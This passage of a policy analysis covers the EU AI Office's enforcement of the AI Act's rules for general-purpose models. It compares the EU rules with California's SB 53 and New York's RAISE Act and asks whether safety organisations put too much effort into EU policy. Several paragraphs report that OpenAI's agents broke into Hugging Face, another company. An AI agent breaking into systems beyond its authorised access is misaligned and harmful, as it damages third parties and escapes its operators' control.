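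Regnier says the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and already work because they have forced companies to give information to regulators, but he declined to give details. Virkkunen says enforcement always begins with requests for information. That is the usual order, and the Office did send its first requests quickly. However, it did not ask detailed questions about the Hugging Face break-in until November, nearly four months after it happened, even though OpenAI had briefed the Commission in July. The Office lacked formal powers until August and had replies from many companies to read, which explains some of the delay but probably not all of it.

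Two possible reasons are a shortage of staff and caution about the United States. The anonymous official told AFP that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. European fines on technology companies under other laws had already angered Washington. If political caution is the main obstacle, more specialists will help the Office understand the answers it receives but will not make the Commission more willing to act on them. In that case, Benifei's demand for political backing may matter more than his demand for staff.

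In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French safety organisation CeSIA asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They did so in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, such as the computation they used or their test results, and they want the EU to be able to check these claims.

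This is the strongest of the criticisms because it does not depend on whether four months is slow. The Office now has a large collection of companies' accounts of their own safety work. It can compare these accounts with one another and with its incident reports, but only independent testing can show whether a model behaves as its developer claims. The Office can order such a test, and this power would make the most use of the safety specialists it has spent two years recruiting, but there is no sign that it has done so.

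### Whether providers have changed their safety practices

No provider is publicly known to have changed how it tests or secures its models because of the Act or the Code. The clearest change a provider has made for the Act concerns transparency. In August 2026 Anthropic explained how it had begun to watermark text written by its Claude models, by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that software can recognise. This can help people recognise text written by AI, but it doesn't prevent a model from hacking a company. In a critical account on the technology site Techdirt, Mike Masnick says Anthropic added the watermark to comply with the Act, but in a way that looks broader than the law requires. Google appears to have already been doing something similar with Gemini.

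Incident reporting relates more directly to safety. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission before the summer's incidents became public, and Virkkunen confirmed that they had filed reports. They might have told some governments anyway, but the Act and the Code gave them a specific reason to tell the Commission. So far, the regulator knows more as a result, though with the gaps Virkkunen described.

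Wright also notes that OpenAI paused a model in August over cybersecurity concerns. The pause was a real change in safety practice, but an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company a few weeks earlier is enough to explain it. There is no evidence that European law played a part, although the Commission's powers began that month.

The Code may have had effects that outsiders cannot see. A company might have hired an outside evaluator or tightened its security to meet a commitment without saying why. But the Code drew heavily on policies that the leading developers already had, so they may have changed little to follow it. Smaller or less cautious developers had more to change, and less is known about what they do.

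The Commission is better placed to find out, because it asked about outside evaluation in August and corrected practices in November, but it has not published the answers. Even when a company reports an improvement, the Commission will need to ask what prompted it, because a developer whose agents have just broken into another business would want to repair its test environment even without the AI Act.

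## Did European safety organisations put too much into EU policy?

Several safety organisations have worked on EU policy since 2021 or earlier, but nobody can yet point to a model that is safer because of their work. People in the field have argued since at least 2022 about whether Europe was the right place for that effort. Only a small share of the field appears to work on the EU, and there is no good evidence that this share is too large. But one popular argument for working in Brussels, that the rest of the world would adopt EU rules, has so far held up poorly for the most advanced models.

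### What overinvestment would mean

Overinvestment here means that the last person hired or euro spent on EU policy would have done more good elsewhere. The work could therefore have been worthwhile overall even if the latest hire was a mistake. A disappointing result in Brussels doesn't prove overinvestment, because the same person might have achieved less in another job.

Safety organisations and their donors had four main alternatives:

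- technical research, which can make models safer under any government's rules, provided that companies use the results;
- national governments in Europe, which vote on EU laws and can weaken them;
- the UK's AI Security Institute, which has more technical staff than the AI Office but no legal powers over companies;
- policy work in the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

Donors can switch between these options more easily than the people they fund can. An American donor can fund a group in California instead of one in Brussels, but a Polish lawyer would struggle to get an influential job in Washington and cannot simply become a machine-learning researcher. Donors could therefore have put too much money into Europe even if most of the Europeans they paid had no better job available.

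### The arguments for Brussels

*Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from early 2022, has the fullest list of arguments. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) It lists both sides without weighing them, but its author thought on balance that the EU mattered, and in the comments called the lack of time and money going into it "an unfortunate mistake". The effective altruism movement then had the equivalent of only about five full-time people working on EU AI policy, ChatGPT did not exist, and the AI Act was still a proposal.

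Much of the case rested on timing, because the EU was about to legally define terms like "accuracy", "robustness" and "general purpose". Laws last a long time, so the author thought these definitions could shape industry practice for 15 to 30 years. The author also doubted that safety-minded people could steer AI companies from the inside. DeepMind had just failed to win more independence from Google, and several safety researchers had left OpenAI. Rules from outside would matter more if influence from inside was not working.

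That reasoning has proved fairly sound. The EU did write binding duties for the developers of the most capable models, wherever they are based. So few people specialised in the subject that each had an unusual chance to influence the text.

The post also suggested that Europe would be stricter than the United States or China, partly because it was behind in AI and would gain from slowing the leaders down. This argument has aged badly, because European politicians have since tended to draw the opposite conclusion from being behind. By May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described a turn in EU policy away from regulation and towards innovation.

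The most recent case for EU work is *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, a February 2026 forum post by a few current and former Commission staff. They estimated that the EU institutions employed roughly two dozen effective altruists or people close to the movement, across all subjects. The Commission alone has about 32,000 staff. They argued that even fairly junior officials can decide technical questions, such as which evaluations AI companies must run, because politicians rarely take an interest in such questions. They admitted that most Commission jobs have little influence, and that outsiders can hardly tell which units matter.

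They also claimed that a recruit's impact is often "entirely counterfactual", meaning that whoever would otherwise have got the job would have done none of that good. This is the weakest part of their case. One commenter replied that the Commission's health and environment departments had employed very idealistic people for decades, whether or not they had heard of effective altruism. The claim is more plausible for the AI Safety unit, where a job may stay empty if a good specialist doesn't take it. The post was also an attempt to recruit future colleagues, and it was written six months before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

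### How EU rules could spread

The largest claimed benefit of working on EU policy was the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for how EU rules can change what happens outside the EU. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules in other markets although no law there requires it, and de jure when other governments pass similar laws.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's theory to the proposed AI Act. A company that must change a product for European customers can sell the changed version everywhere or maintain two versions. They expected it to choose a single version more often under five conditions:

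1. The EU market is large, and the companies serving it also sell elsewhere.
2. EU rules are stricter than other countries' rules, since otherwise there is nothing to spread.
3. The EU has enough expertise to write and enforce workable rules.
4. Customers keep buying when compliance makes a product somewhat worse or more expensive, and companies cannot easily escape the rules.
5. Maintaining two versions is expensive, for example because they have to diverge early in development.

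They tentatively concluded that both forms were likely for parts of the Act. This raised the value of working on the text, because a clause could improve or harm practice worldwide, depending on how well it was written. Anderljung later helped write the Code of Practice.

Siegmann and Anderljung made their firmest predictions about high-risk systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers, which the Commission estimated at 5–15% of the EU market. Nobody can test those predictions yet, because the Digital Omnibus has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They were more cautious about what they called foundation models, because the proposal had no chapter on them. They thought developers might make these models meet EU requirements by default, so that customers could build lawful products on them.

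The five conditions only partly hold for frontier models. Training is so expensive that a developer will rarely build a separate model for Europe, so if it has to remove a dangerous ability to meet European rules, that ability is gone everywhere. But much of the Code concerns documents and procedures, and a company can send a risk report to the AI Office without giving anything to a regulator in Japan. The third condition is also doubtful while the AI Safety unit has about 40 people.

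There may be one small example of the de facto form. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that the Act's disclosure rules would lead companies to label AI-generated content in other countries too. Anthropic now watermarks text from its Claude models, apparently more broadly than the Act requires. If it does so outside Europe because of the Act, the prediction was right, although watermarks have little to do with severe risks.

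### What California and New York took from Europe

Two American laws offer a better test, because they cover the same developers as the Code's safety chapter. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act on 19 December. Both require large developers to report serious incidents and to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, similar to the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires.

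In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine treats SB 53 as an imitation of the EU AI Act. She recalls that the EU's data-protection law inspired California's privacy law, and says that California has "once again followed suit". The EU AI Act did take effect a year before Newsom signed SB 53, but the order of events inside California suggests that the bill had a different origin.

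In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill that already required developers to write safety protocols and have outsiders audit them. Newsom vetoed it that September, two months before the first draft of the Code. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025. SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, said the same when Senator Scott Wiener announced the relevant amendments on 9 July 2025, the day before the final Code appeared.

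The main idea was in California's own vetoed bill before any draft of the Code existed, though Wiener's staff could also have read the earlier drafts, which had been public for eight months.

The details of the laws also differ:

| | EU Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
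| Revenue needed for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Outside evaluation | Required by the Code, with two exceptions | Developers disclose how far they used it | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Large-scale manipulation | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
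| Models used only inside the company | Disputed | Covered | Covered |

The two right-hand columns show a case of copying, in which New York took parts of its law from California's. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was rather different, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, Hochul's amendments removed the ban, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and added California's revenue threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital.

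Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law requiring independent audits of developers' safety practices. According to Dunne (2026), the three state laws appear coordinated and share definitions. As far as the comparison shows, none of these definitions came from Brussels.

American policy has also influenced the EU's rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington that covers events up to June 2026, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. It finds that most of the state bills took their compute threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order, and that the AI Act's negotiators used the same threshold as a benchmark. It concludes that the American and European rules probably developed together rather than spreading from the EU.

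The companies' own safety frameworks are also weak evidence for a Brussels effect. The Code's drafters drew on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which twenty leading developers had signed in May 2024. A University of Oxford study cited by CSIS found that published company frameworks closely matched the Code's measures in 2025. Several of the frameworks predate the Code, so the match does not show that the companies followed Europe. The EU added legal duties to what the companies had already promised.

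In early 2025 Laura Caroli wrote in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that a successful Code would probably set the standard for AI safety rules worldwide. That autumn, Risto Uuk told Transformer that leading developers had expressed interest in using the Code as a baseline everywhere. They may still do so, but no developer is publicly known to have changed its testing outside the EU because of the Code.

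### What this does to the case for EU work

Without much of a Brussels effect, the case for EU policy work rests mostly on the law's direct effects, which could still be large. When CSIS looked at estimates from the research group Epoch AI in May 2026, three known models were above California's threshold and around fifteen more were between that and the EU's lower one. The EU's rules cover more kinds of harm than California's and, by this count, about six times as many models, though the estimates are uncertain.

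The American laws seem to reach further in one respect. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and to send summaries of these assessments to a state office. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's Act applies before a model reaches the market, so someone who worries most about what happens inside a company might reasonably have preferred to work on SB 53.

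The same people often worked on policy in both the EU and the US. Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 before he worked on the Code, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and the California experts' report. CSIS adds that many of the same civil-society organisations took part in both places, some with the same donors.

This overlap makes it hard to separate the return on EU work from that on American work. Drafting the Code probably taught people things they could use in California. But Californians had developed similar ideas without waiting for Brussels, so donors who mainly wanted American rules could have paid for American work directly.

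### The arguments against

The oldest objection is that Europe does not build the most advanced models. The early 2022 post cited a count of 74 AGI projects, only ten of them in the EU. Mistral AI is still the only EU company that people commonly mention alongside the leading laboratories. The law covers anyone who sells in Europe, wherever they are based, so this objection is not decisive. It is stronger where developers can do without European customers, or where the most important work is military, since the EU has no equivalent of the American defence research agencies.

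A forum user called MathiasKB developed this point in January 2022, in *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*. If AI improved gradually and companies sold each new version, they would want access to the European market, and the Brussels effect could work. If a few governments and companies were instead racing for a sudden, decisive advantage, the winner would gain so much that losing that market would hardly matter. Companies slowed by EU rules would move or lose the race, and member states would block rules that conflicted with their national interests.

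The events of 2026 partly fit both scenarios. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell a steady series of models in Europe, and they signed the Code. But the American export controls that delayed the EU's testing of Mythos were closer to the second scenario, because they overrode companies' incentive to sell in Europe. According to CSIS, an order of 12 June barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

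American officials also need such a law less. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The agreements are voluntary, so a company could presumably withdraw. Still, a good evaluator at the American centre may see a dangerous model earlier than one at the AI Office. For that reason, US policy is the alternative that has gained most since 2022. Few Europeans can work at the centre, so this argument applies more to where funders send money than to where Europeans should work.

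One commenter on the early 2022 post also thought that governing AGI would require quick, decisive action, and doubted that the EU could manage it even at its best. The author agreed about emergencies of three to six months, but thought that European laws had more lasting effects than American executive orders. The hope was that a specialised regulator would already exist when an emergency came. One did exist when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it still took nearly four months to send detailed questions, so the commenter looks closer to right so far.

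Slowness matters even more to people who expect AGI soon. The post conceded that EU legislation would have little effect if AGI arrived within about five years, because companies would not have time to adapt. That period ends in early 2027, only a few months after the Commission's powers over model providers began.

Weaker political support and American pressure lower the value of policy work in Brussels, because rules offer little protection if the Commission is afraid to enforce them. They can also make an additional advocate more valuable, since saving one useful clause when politicians want to cut a law may achieve more than advocacy did when everyone supported it. The rules for general-purpose models survived the Digital Omnibus intact, but nobody has shown how much credit safety organisations deserve for that.

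The post also warned that EU rules might slow American research more than Chinese research, because American companies earn more in Europe, and so help China to build AGI first. This worry depends on the rules being a serious burden. A Code that mostly repeats what the leading American developers had already promised requires little new from them, so it is unlikely to make them fall behind China, but it also may not have made them much safer.

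### Scarce people and their careers

Legal work can also occupy people who are needed for research. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* complains that the rules for general-purpose models come with hundreds of pages of non-binding guidelines, codes and templates, all of which add ambiguity. This overstates the case, since the underlying duties are binding. But somebody in each organisation has to read the pages, and a researcher who spends a month commenting on definitions has a month less for experiments.

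How much EU work takes away from technical safety research depends on what the technical people do. Building a test for loss of control under the Commission's safety tender is much the same work as researchers do at METR or Apollo Research, and other governments could use similar methods even if the test itself stays private. Technical people who argue about the wording of a measure produce little that is useful outside the EU. Most of the people known to work on EU policy at safety organisations are policy specialists, so the loss to technical research was probably modest. It would be larger if experienced evaluators spent much of their time on EU policy.

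The comments from early 2022 show a similar disagreement about careers. The post's author said that networks and knowledge of one region do not transfer, so working in Brussels is poor preparation for working in Washington or Beijing. Another commenter described a halo effect, where people known in government as experts on one technology are listened to on others too. But that mostly helps people who stay in Brussels.

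Some people have moved from EU institutions to posts outside the EU anyway. At least two AI Office staff moved to the UK's institute in 2025, and Caroli went from the European Parliament to a fellowship at CSIS in Washington, where she compared the EU's rules with American ones. These may be exceptions, and people who can test models probably move more easily than people who know the EU's procedures. That gives a young researcher a reason to learn to evaluate models before spending several years on policy.

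### How large a share of the field

The three safety organisations with usable entries in the Transparency Register together declare 6.35 full-time equivalents for EU affairs. No register lists everyone who works on AI safety, so the table below divides this figure by three assumed sizes for the worldwide field. It also divides a deliberately generous count of 52, which adds the eight people once on the Centre for Future Generations' AI team and all 38 people in the AI Safety unit.

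| Assumed size of the field (FTE) | Declared lobbyists (6.35) | Generous count (52) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.3% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

Both parts of the calculation could be far off. The declared figure leaves out several organisations and anyone whose research on the EU does not count as lobbying. The generous count includes taxpayer-funded officials from outside the safety field. The size of the field depends on whether one includes safety teams at AI companies, doctoral students and people who work on policy in general. The lowest assumption about its size is probably too low, since the UK's institute alone had about 90 technical staff in August 2025. A reasonable guess is between 1% and 5%.

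A rough estimate of spending gives a similar impression. The Future Society's budget, Talos's projected budget, the Future of Life Institute's declared spending on EU advocacy and a quarter of the Centre for Future Generations' spending add up to about €7 million a year. These figures come from four different years, include some work outside the EU and leave out several groups. Moving €7 million to the UK's institute, which started with £100 million, would have made little difference there, but it could matter much more to small research groups or American campaigns.

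The low share of the field's resources spent on EU policy limits how much the rest of the field can have lost, though even 1% would be too much if EU rules achieved nothing. The organisations also seem to have grown mainly with new money, and there is no known case of one cutting technical research to do more in Brussels. There is therefore little support for the strongest complaint, that EU policy work took a large amount of resources away from the rest of the field. A narrower complaint, that some of the most recent spending would have been more useful in the United States, could easily be right.

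### Too much, or at the wrong stage

A group can spend a sensible total on EU policy but at the wrong time. The policy work had roughly three stages: the law until 2024, the Code until July 2025, and enforcement since then. Work on the first two could not wait. For example, once the Act's definition of systemic risk was law, more money could not easily change it. Only about five people from the movement were working on the subject in early 2022, so they probably did too little work on the law's text.

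The risk now is that safety organisations will keep doing what worked before. The February 2026 post argued that one more person could often do more good working in the institutions than advocating from outside, and since August the Commission's staff have had powers that no advocate has. Safety organisations have partly adjusted by taking up enforcement and contract work for the AI Office. But donors cannot directly increase the number of officials, because the Commission decides how many to hire.

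Donors can fund independent testing organisations, which would be useful in more than one place. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed compulsory annual audits starting in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but legislators later removed them. Illinois now requires audits and will need people to carry them out. An extra team of good evaluators could work there, with the UK's institute, or for providers that would otherwise tell the AI Office they could not find an evaluator. The team would keep most of its value even if the EU never enforced its rules properly.

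Another specialist in the wording of the Act would be a much riskier investment. If the AI Office lacks the skill to challenge a company, a legal adviser outside the Commission can do little about it. If it lacks the political will, pressure on member states and Parliament may help more than another technical memo. National governments deserve particular attention because they will have to approve any future change to the Act, and CSIS reports that their representatives were reluctant from the start to impose duties on frontier developers. Commission staff wrote in the February post that policy work in the member states was, if anything, even more neglected than work in Brussels.
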